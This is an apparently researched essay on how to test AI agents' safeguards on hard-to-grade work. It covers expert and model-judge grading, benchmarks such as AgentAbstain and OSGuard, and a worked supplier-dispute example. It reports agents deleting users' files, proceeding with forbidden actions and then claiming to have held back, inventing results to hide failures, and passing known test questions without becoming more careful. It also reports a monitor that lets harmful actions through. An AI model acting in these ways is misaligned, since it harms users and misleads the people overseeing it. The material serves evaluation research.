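The deletions are poor evidence of gradeability bias because ordinary code could have graded them, as it could have graded the earlier deletions by coding agents. For instance, it could have compared the names of the deleted machines with the names the user gave.

Several other gaps explain the case better. One is the choice of hazards. OpenAI's evaluation concentrates on whether an agent overwrites a user's changes, so an agent can pass it and still mishandle the HOME setting. Another is that Codex restricts file changes to the current project by default, so a test run with the default settings would not show what happens when a user turns the restriction off.

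Rarity is another possible explanation. If the failure occurs once in 20,000 sessions, a suite of 300 runs will almost certainly miss it. Even 86,496 runs, the total in the V3AST-Bench study, would produce only about four cases. If the failure occurs once in 2 million sessions, that many runs would probably produce none.

Gradeability might have contributed indirectly. Designers often run agents in disposable containers because they are easy to reset, and the home folder in a new container may hold nothing of value. A grader that inspected only the project files would not detect the home folder's deletion. Testers could check this by placing files in the home folder, giving the agent full access, and assigning tasks that need a temporary folder. If a simple file check exposed the fault, the obstacle would have been the environment's design rather than the lack of a suitable grader.

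It is also unclear whether the published tests were falsely reassuring. Sol's score of 0.83 meant that it failed to protect data in 17% of test runs, so the results did not prove that it would not delete files. According to the system card, Sol took unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, and users should supervise it, especially on long tasks.

### Contrary evidence from METR's tasks

If gradeability made a large difference to how well agents work, signs of it might appear within METR's tasks. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that METR rated as messier. But the later analysis *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* found little support for the idea that measurable task properties, such as how easily an agent can check its own score, explain where models do unusually well.

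The null result is a reason to be cautious about claims that agents are far better at tasks that are easy to verify, though the author attributes it partly to how uniform METR's suite is.

In a linear regression, the uncertainty in a property's estimated effect is inversely proportional to how widely the property varies and to the square root of the number of tasks. If gradeability varied only a quarter as much in METR's suite as in real work, researchers would need 4² = 16 times as many tasks to estimate its effect equally well. The suite's 230 or so tasks would then be about as informative as 14 tasks covering the full range. The true variation is unknown, so the analysis may have missed a large effect, or there may be none.

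The analysis also concerns the tasks agents can complete, and safeguards may follow a different pattern. For example, how well an agent negotiates might not predict whether it asks before sending an offer.

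## Can tasks without a simple automatic grader be tested?

Testers already score agents on work that no simple program can grade. They pay experts to review it, have language models judge it, or check only whether the agent stopped before a risky step. All three methods let a suite include more kinds of work, but they are poor at detecting harm that appears after the run ends.

### Paying experts to compare finished work

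*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals created from their own past work. The contributors had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. For each task, they supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the finished product. Other people then reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

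An expert in the relevant occupation grades the agent by reading the request and comparing the agent's work with a human's, without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes mentioned itself by name.

An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. The main results used nine comparisons per task for each model. If each took as long as a first comparison, grading one model on the 220 tasks would take about 3,600 hours (220 × 9 × 109 minutes) and cost about $170,000. Graders probably work faster when they see a task again, but professionals this experienced also earn more than the median wage.

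Pairs of experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie from one and a clear preference from the other as half an agreement. Graders who chose by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. These disagreements partly average out over 220 tasks, but they matter more for rare harms, where a few verdicts can decide the result.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and took some from other sources. The final benchmark has 240 projects, in fields including video, architecture and game development. The projects took a person a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

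Three graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but an agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Each review took only 11.4 minutes on average, and the graders agreed 94.4% of the time. That agreement is weak evidence of reliable grading because the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Two of the researchers provided better evidence by regrading 50 randomly chosen projects and finding no acceptable work that the graders had rejected. When graders judged which of two agents did better, agreement fell to 57%, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement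 on whether work is acceptable to fall too as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to spot.

### Most human review measures quality

One GDPval result comes close to measuring irreversible harm. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to the human version. The experts rated about 3% of the sample as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

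That figure is not a rate of irreversible harm, because a client might catch a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it. The second group also saw only work that had lost, so the figure leaves out dangerous errors in work that the first graders preferred, such as a polished legal memo with one disastrous clause. In 23% of the ratings, the second group thought GPT-5's version was better, so not all of the work in the sample was clearly a failure.

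The Remote Labor Index measures only whether a client would accept the work, and its selection rules remove much of the work where an agent could harm a relationship. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tasks that require client interaction, teamwork or live services, and tasks whose results take time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also told the agents "Do not ask any questions", so the agents could not ask for confirmation as a safeguard. GDPval likewise leaves out communication between people and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge.

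Like the safety suites, both benchmarks therefore leave out slow feedback and outside people. These choices suit a measure of how well agents produce finished work. A suite for safeguard coverage could use the same graders, but they would have to judge different things, such as which actions were irreversible and how much harm each might cause.

### Turning finished work into a test

An expert can grade a task more cheaply if they have just done it themselves. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way for software engineers to create test tasks during their normal work:

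1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what they want to achieve.
2. After finishing, the engineer saves the result. A language model expands the notes into full instructions and drafts conditions for a model judge, and the engineer can check them.
3. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
4. The model judge grades the attempt, or the engineer compares it with their own work.

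The post estimates that the engineer could decide whether the agent's work is a fair substitute in less than 5% of the time it took to make the task, or under 24 minutes for an eight-hour task. If testers put as much time into grading a task as a person needs to do it once, they can do about 20 gradings. In GDPval, a first comparison took 27% of the time needed to do the task, perhaps partly because the graders had to learn what the task involved.

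The post gives no results, so the 5% figure is a guess. But the proposal would reduce gradeability bias in task selection, because the tasks would come from work engineers were already doing and wouldn't be chosen for having a checkable result. Some selection would remain, since engineers might not bother to save a frustrating task or might not be allowed to share a confidential one. The post also concedes that some work, such as strategy documents and exploratory research, would remain hard to grade. It suggests testing the skills this work requires indirectly, through larger projects with a clear goal that an agent can reach only by setting priorities well.

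In a comment on the post, a reader who looks after live systems also judges work by its quality, asking whether a change will break later and wake someone at 2 a.m. An engineer can't know that an hour after finishing the work. One remedy would be to revise the grading conditions after six months, when the engineer has learned which shortcuts caused trouble. Engineers could also note where they made a backup or asked a colleague before going ahead, so that testers could check whether an agent takes the same precautions.

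### How reliable are model judges?

A model judge marks each criterion in a rubric separately, and a fixed formula turns the marks into a score. Grading this way costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, so testers can grade thousands of runs.

GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often when it graded capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own output. They also had to exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access, and they still recommend using human experts for grading.

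A judge can also have a high average agreement rate with experts and still miss rare harms. Suppose 2% of runs contain a harmful concession and the judge misses all of them. If it is right about every other run, it will agree with a perfect expert 98% of the time. Testers therefore need to measure the share of harmful runs that the judge catches. They can plant known harms in a sample of runs, or have experts read runs that the judge passed.

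Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of runs independently, the majority is wrong on about 3%. If all three misread the same 8% of runs, the majority will be wrong on at least 8%, however often the testers repeat the grading. Models trained on similar text might well make the same mistakes, such as treating a courteous apology as harmless when a lawyer would read it as an admission.

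### Simulated tools and simulated people

Language models can also simulate the test environment, an approach to testing agents that ToolEmu introduced in 2023. When the agent calls a tool, a language model writes a plausible reply, so designers can test how the agent handles a bank transfer or a building's alarm system without programming either one. A language model can play an angry customer or a stubborn supplier in the same way.

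A simulation can be wrong without anyone noticing. A simulated tool may accept a command that the real one would reject, or lose a change that it reported earlier. A simulated supplier may accept a polite refusal that would offend a real one. If the same model plays the agent, the supplier and the judge, the test may not reveal the model's mistaken ideas about how suppliers behave.

*AgentAbstain* avoids some of these problems by having models write the simulated tools in advance as ordinary code. The same call in the same state then always gives the same reply, and testers can reset the environment exactly. A pipeline of language models generated all 42 environments and their 541 tools, and automated tests checked them before use. This works well for a calendar or a payment system, but a supplier's reaction to an email is much harder to write as fixed code.

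### Breaking a judgment into facts

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make model judges more reliable by asking them smaller questions. The system divides a verdict into facts about the run. A program reads some of these facts from the record, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest. The system then writes the rules in a formal language called Dafny, and a logic solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

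In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver rejects the trip because the hotel stay starts a day before the flight arrives. A model judge that considers everything at once might overlook the one-day difference.

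Zhou, Sheng and colleagues compared the system with a plain model judge on runs by seven agents. Claude Opus 4.5 was the underlying judge in both cases. They report an average improvement of 16.6%. Averaging their published results for the seven agents gives:

| Test set | What the judge has to detect | Plain judge | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 60% | 76% |
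| VitaBench | Broken requirements in everyday tasks such as ordering food | 66% | 75% |
| Deceivers | Agents that invent results to hide a failure | 65% | 94% |

These percentages measure agreement with other models. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judge every run three times, and used the majority verdict as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore helped set the answers and was also the judge under test. The results are good evidence that the system reproduces the panel's verdicts better than a single model does. They don't show that people would agree with those verdicts, and any mistake the panel shares would count as correct.

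The solver's proof covers only the logic, so if the model wrongly reports that an email contains no admission of fault, the solver will reach a wrong conclusion. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from how the language model chose the facts or read them from the record. The method should therefore work best where experts can list in advance the facts that matter. It suits a question such as "Did the agent reveal that the company has no other supplier?" better than "Was the settlement fair?", which may not break down into an agreed set of smaller questions.

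The system can also guide an agent while it works. Claude Opus 4.5 raised its safety score from 70.7% to 99.8% after three rounds of feedback on which rules it had broken. That increase is also a reason to keep a test suite's questions hidden, since an agent that knows them can satisfy each one without becoming more careful about anything else.

### Scoring the decision instead of the outcome

A test can also end when the agent makes the decision being tested. For example, if an agent should ask before it sends an irrevocable offer, a program can check whether it asked, without simulating what the offer would have led to. This makes some hard-to-grade tasks gradeable, as long as the designer knows which decision was right.

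AgentAbstain uses this approach in 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing account number or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chose at random would pass at most 25% of the pairs.

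In about half of the pairs, the agent's task is to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. For these, a program checks the log of tool calls for that action, and a model judge decides whether the agent refuses or asks for clarification in its final message. The other pairs are only requests for information, so the model judge alone grades them. The judge is GPT-5.4, which is also one of the 17 models tested.

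The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models got 81% of tasks right when they should act and 59% when they should hold back. They did best when the necessary tool was missing (67% of pairs) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). The supplier dispute is mainly a case of conflicting evidence, since the delivery note and the warehouse count disagree.

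The designers sorted what agents did when they should have held back:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no forbidden action, but did not clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Agents in the last group could do the most damage, because the user would believe that nothing had happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Someone who read only an agent's closing message might credit it with noticing the problem.

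AgentAbstain also includes cases of "accidental safety". Three models, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ordered a $5 million bank transfer when they should have held back. The transfer failed only because the simulated account did not contain enough money. A state check that compared the balance before and after would have recorded no harm, even though the models had tried to send the money. Scoring the attempted call avoids this mistake. Designers who prefer to check outcomes should make sure the dangerous action can succeed, for instance by putting enough money in the account.

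Agents were about as cautious when their actions would change something as when they were only asked for information. The judge found a refusal or a question in 63% of responses to the first kind of task and 62% of responses to the second. Some of the changes were minor, so this is not a comparison between irreversible harm and harmless requests. But the result doesn't support the hope that agents make most of their mistakes where little is at stake.

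The method's main weakness is that the designer must choose the right decision in advance. Three annotators reviewed 100 of AgentAbstain's pairs, and each judged between 94 and 98 to be well designed, so people can agree about cases with one clear reason to stop. Real disputes often involve several weak reasons to stop, and experienced buyers may disagree about whether to pause. A good score also shows only that the agent stopped, not that the person it asks would recognise the danger.

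### Do good single decisions make whole tasks safe?

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested whether a monitor that judges single actions well also makes complete tasks safer. The monitor, which they call a guardrail, sees the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's next action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe.

The first part of the benchmark has 324 actions labelled by human annotators. The best guardrail, built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. The second part has 45 complete computer tasks, each with a trap that the user's instruction doesn't mention. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites that the agent should leave alone. A program checks that the agent finished the task and preserved everything it should have.

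| 45 complete tasks | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 | 28 |
| Finished, but with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after the guardrail blocked three attempts | – | 2 |

The guardrail's success on single actions mostly did not carry over to whole runs. It made one harmful run safe and stopped another, leaving 15 harmful runs, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Its published scores imply that it recognised roughly 70% of the unsafe actions in the first part. If each harmful run had depended on one unsafe action and the guardrail had caught 70% of those, only about five harmful runs would have remained.

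Part of the explanation is that accuracy varied with where the actions came from, which the 79.9% average doesn't show. Most of the unsafe actions in the first part came from a model instructed to propose something unsafe, and the guardrail was good at spotting them. On actions from the tasks with traps, the four guardrails tested were right only 43% to 57% of the time. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran complete tasks with just one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one guardrail, so a different pair might do better. A difference of two runs out of 45 is also too small to measure the benefit precisely.

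All the harms in OSGuard are gradeable, so gradeability bias does not explain the gap between its two parts. The gap is still a reason for caution about using tests of isolated decisions to cover hard-to-grade work. AgentAbstain is stronger in this respect because the agent has to work through the task and reach the decision itself. In the categories where the reason to stop appeared during the run, 74% of the agents that failed had seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on.

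### Three tests for the supplier dispute

A company could test its agent on disputes like the one over missing parts in several ways.

**Human review.** The company chooses 20 disputes that its buyers settled at least a year ago and restores the contracts, delivery notes and emails as they stood at the start. The agent negotiates with a person or a model that plays the supplier. Three experienced buyers read each exchange without knowing whether an agent or a colleague wrote it. They mark every sentence that commits the company to something, say whether the company could withdraw the commitment, and estimate a low and a high cost. With five runs per dispute, this takes 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 reviews, or about $26,000 at GDPval's average cost. Because the disputes are old, the buyers also know whether the supplier later raised its prices, but the supplier was reacting to a colleague's emails and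 might have reacted differently to the agent's.

**A model can judge the agent's emails.** One language model plays the supplier and receives private facts, such as whether the missing box ever left its warehouse. A judge model from a different developer then answers narrow questions about each email, such as whether the agent said that the company had miscounted, revealed that the company has no other source for the part, or promised a payment or a future order. A program applies the company's rules to the answers, for example that nobody may admit a mistake before the warehouse has recounted. This test can run thousands of times. Its main weakness is the list of questions, because the judge will miss any kind of damaging sentence that the buyers did not think of.

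A designer can test only the agent's decision to act or ask by writing two versions of the dispute. In one, the recount is complete and a manager has approved a settlement of up to $5,000, so the agent should send the offer. In the other, the supplier's draft agreement contains a new clause that accepts liability for late deliveries, so the agent should ask first. A program checks whether the agent tried to send its acceptance before asking. Asking is a safeguard only if the manager notices the clause, so the designer can also show the agent's request to real managers and count how many do. The test costs little and is nearly automatic, but it covers only the problems that the designer planted.

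The company can combine these tests by using the model judge on every run and having people review the runs it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and buyers confirm that 40 of those are harmful. The buyers also read 95 of the 950 runs that the judge passed, and find three harmful ones. Since they read one in ten of the passed runs, the judge probably missed about 30 harmful runs, which brings the total to about 70. At one buyer per run, this takes 145 reviews instead of 1,000 and costs about $12,000 instead of $86,000. However, because the estimate of missed runs is based on only three cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 85. If the missed harms are severe, the company should pay for a larger sample.

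To learn how real suppliers behave at the next renewal, the company would have to follow its agent's real disputes for a year, with a buyer approving each email before it goes out.

### What a suite should report

Even a suite that uses all of these methods will leave some tasks out, so designers should publish how many tasks they considered, how many they rejected and why. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues) does most of this. It lists its exclusion rules, reports how many projects were collected and kept, and states that only 43 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork met its criteria. Adding a count of the projects rejected under each rule would let readers separate tasks dropped for privacy from those dropped because nobody could grade them on the spot.

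Designers should start this record before they filter any tasks and, if possible, draw the candidates from a log of real work. They should give one main reason for each rejection, so that the counts add up. People who know the work should then estimate, as a range, how much of the agent's expected harm each group of rejected tasks accounts for, and publish their disagreements.

An invented report for a suite that kept 250 of 400 candidate tasks might look like this:

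| Reason for rejection | Tasks | Share of expected harm left untested |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable verdict, even from experts | 60 | 5% to 15% |
| Depends on people outside the test | 40 | 10% to 20% |
| Result takes months to appear | 30 | 5% to 10% |
| Duplicates a task in the suite | 20 | None |
| Total | 150 | 20% to 45% |

If safeguards prevent 95% of the harm in the tasks that remain in the suite, the earlier coverage bounds put true coverage between 52% and 97%. The designers should report that range next to the 95%. They can also use the table to decide what to test next. Tasks that depend on outside people account for the most untested harm, so adding a few expert-graded negotiation tasks would probably narrow the range more than adding another hundred file-deletion tasks.
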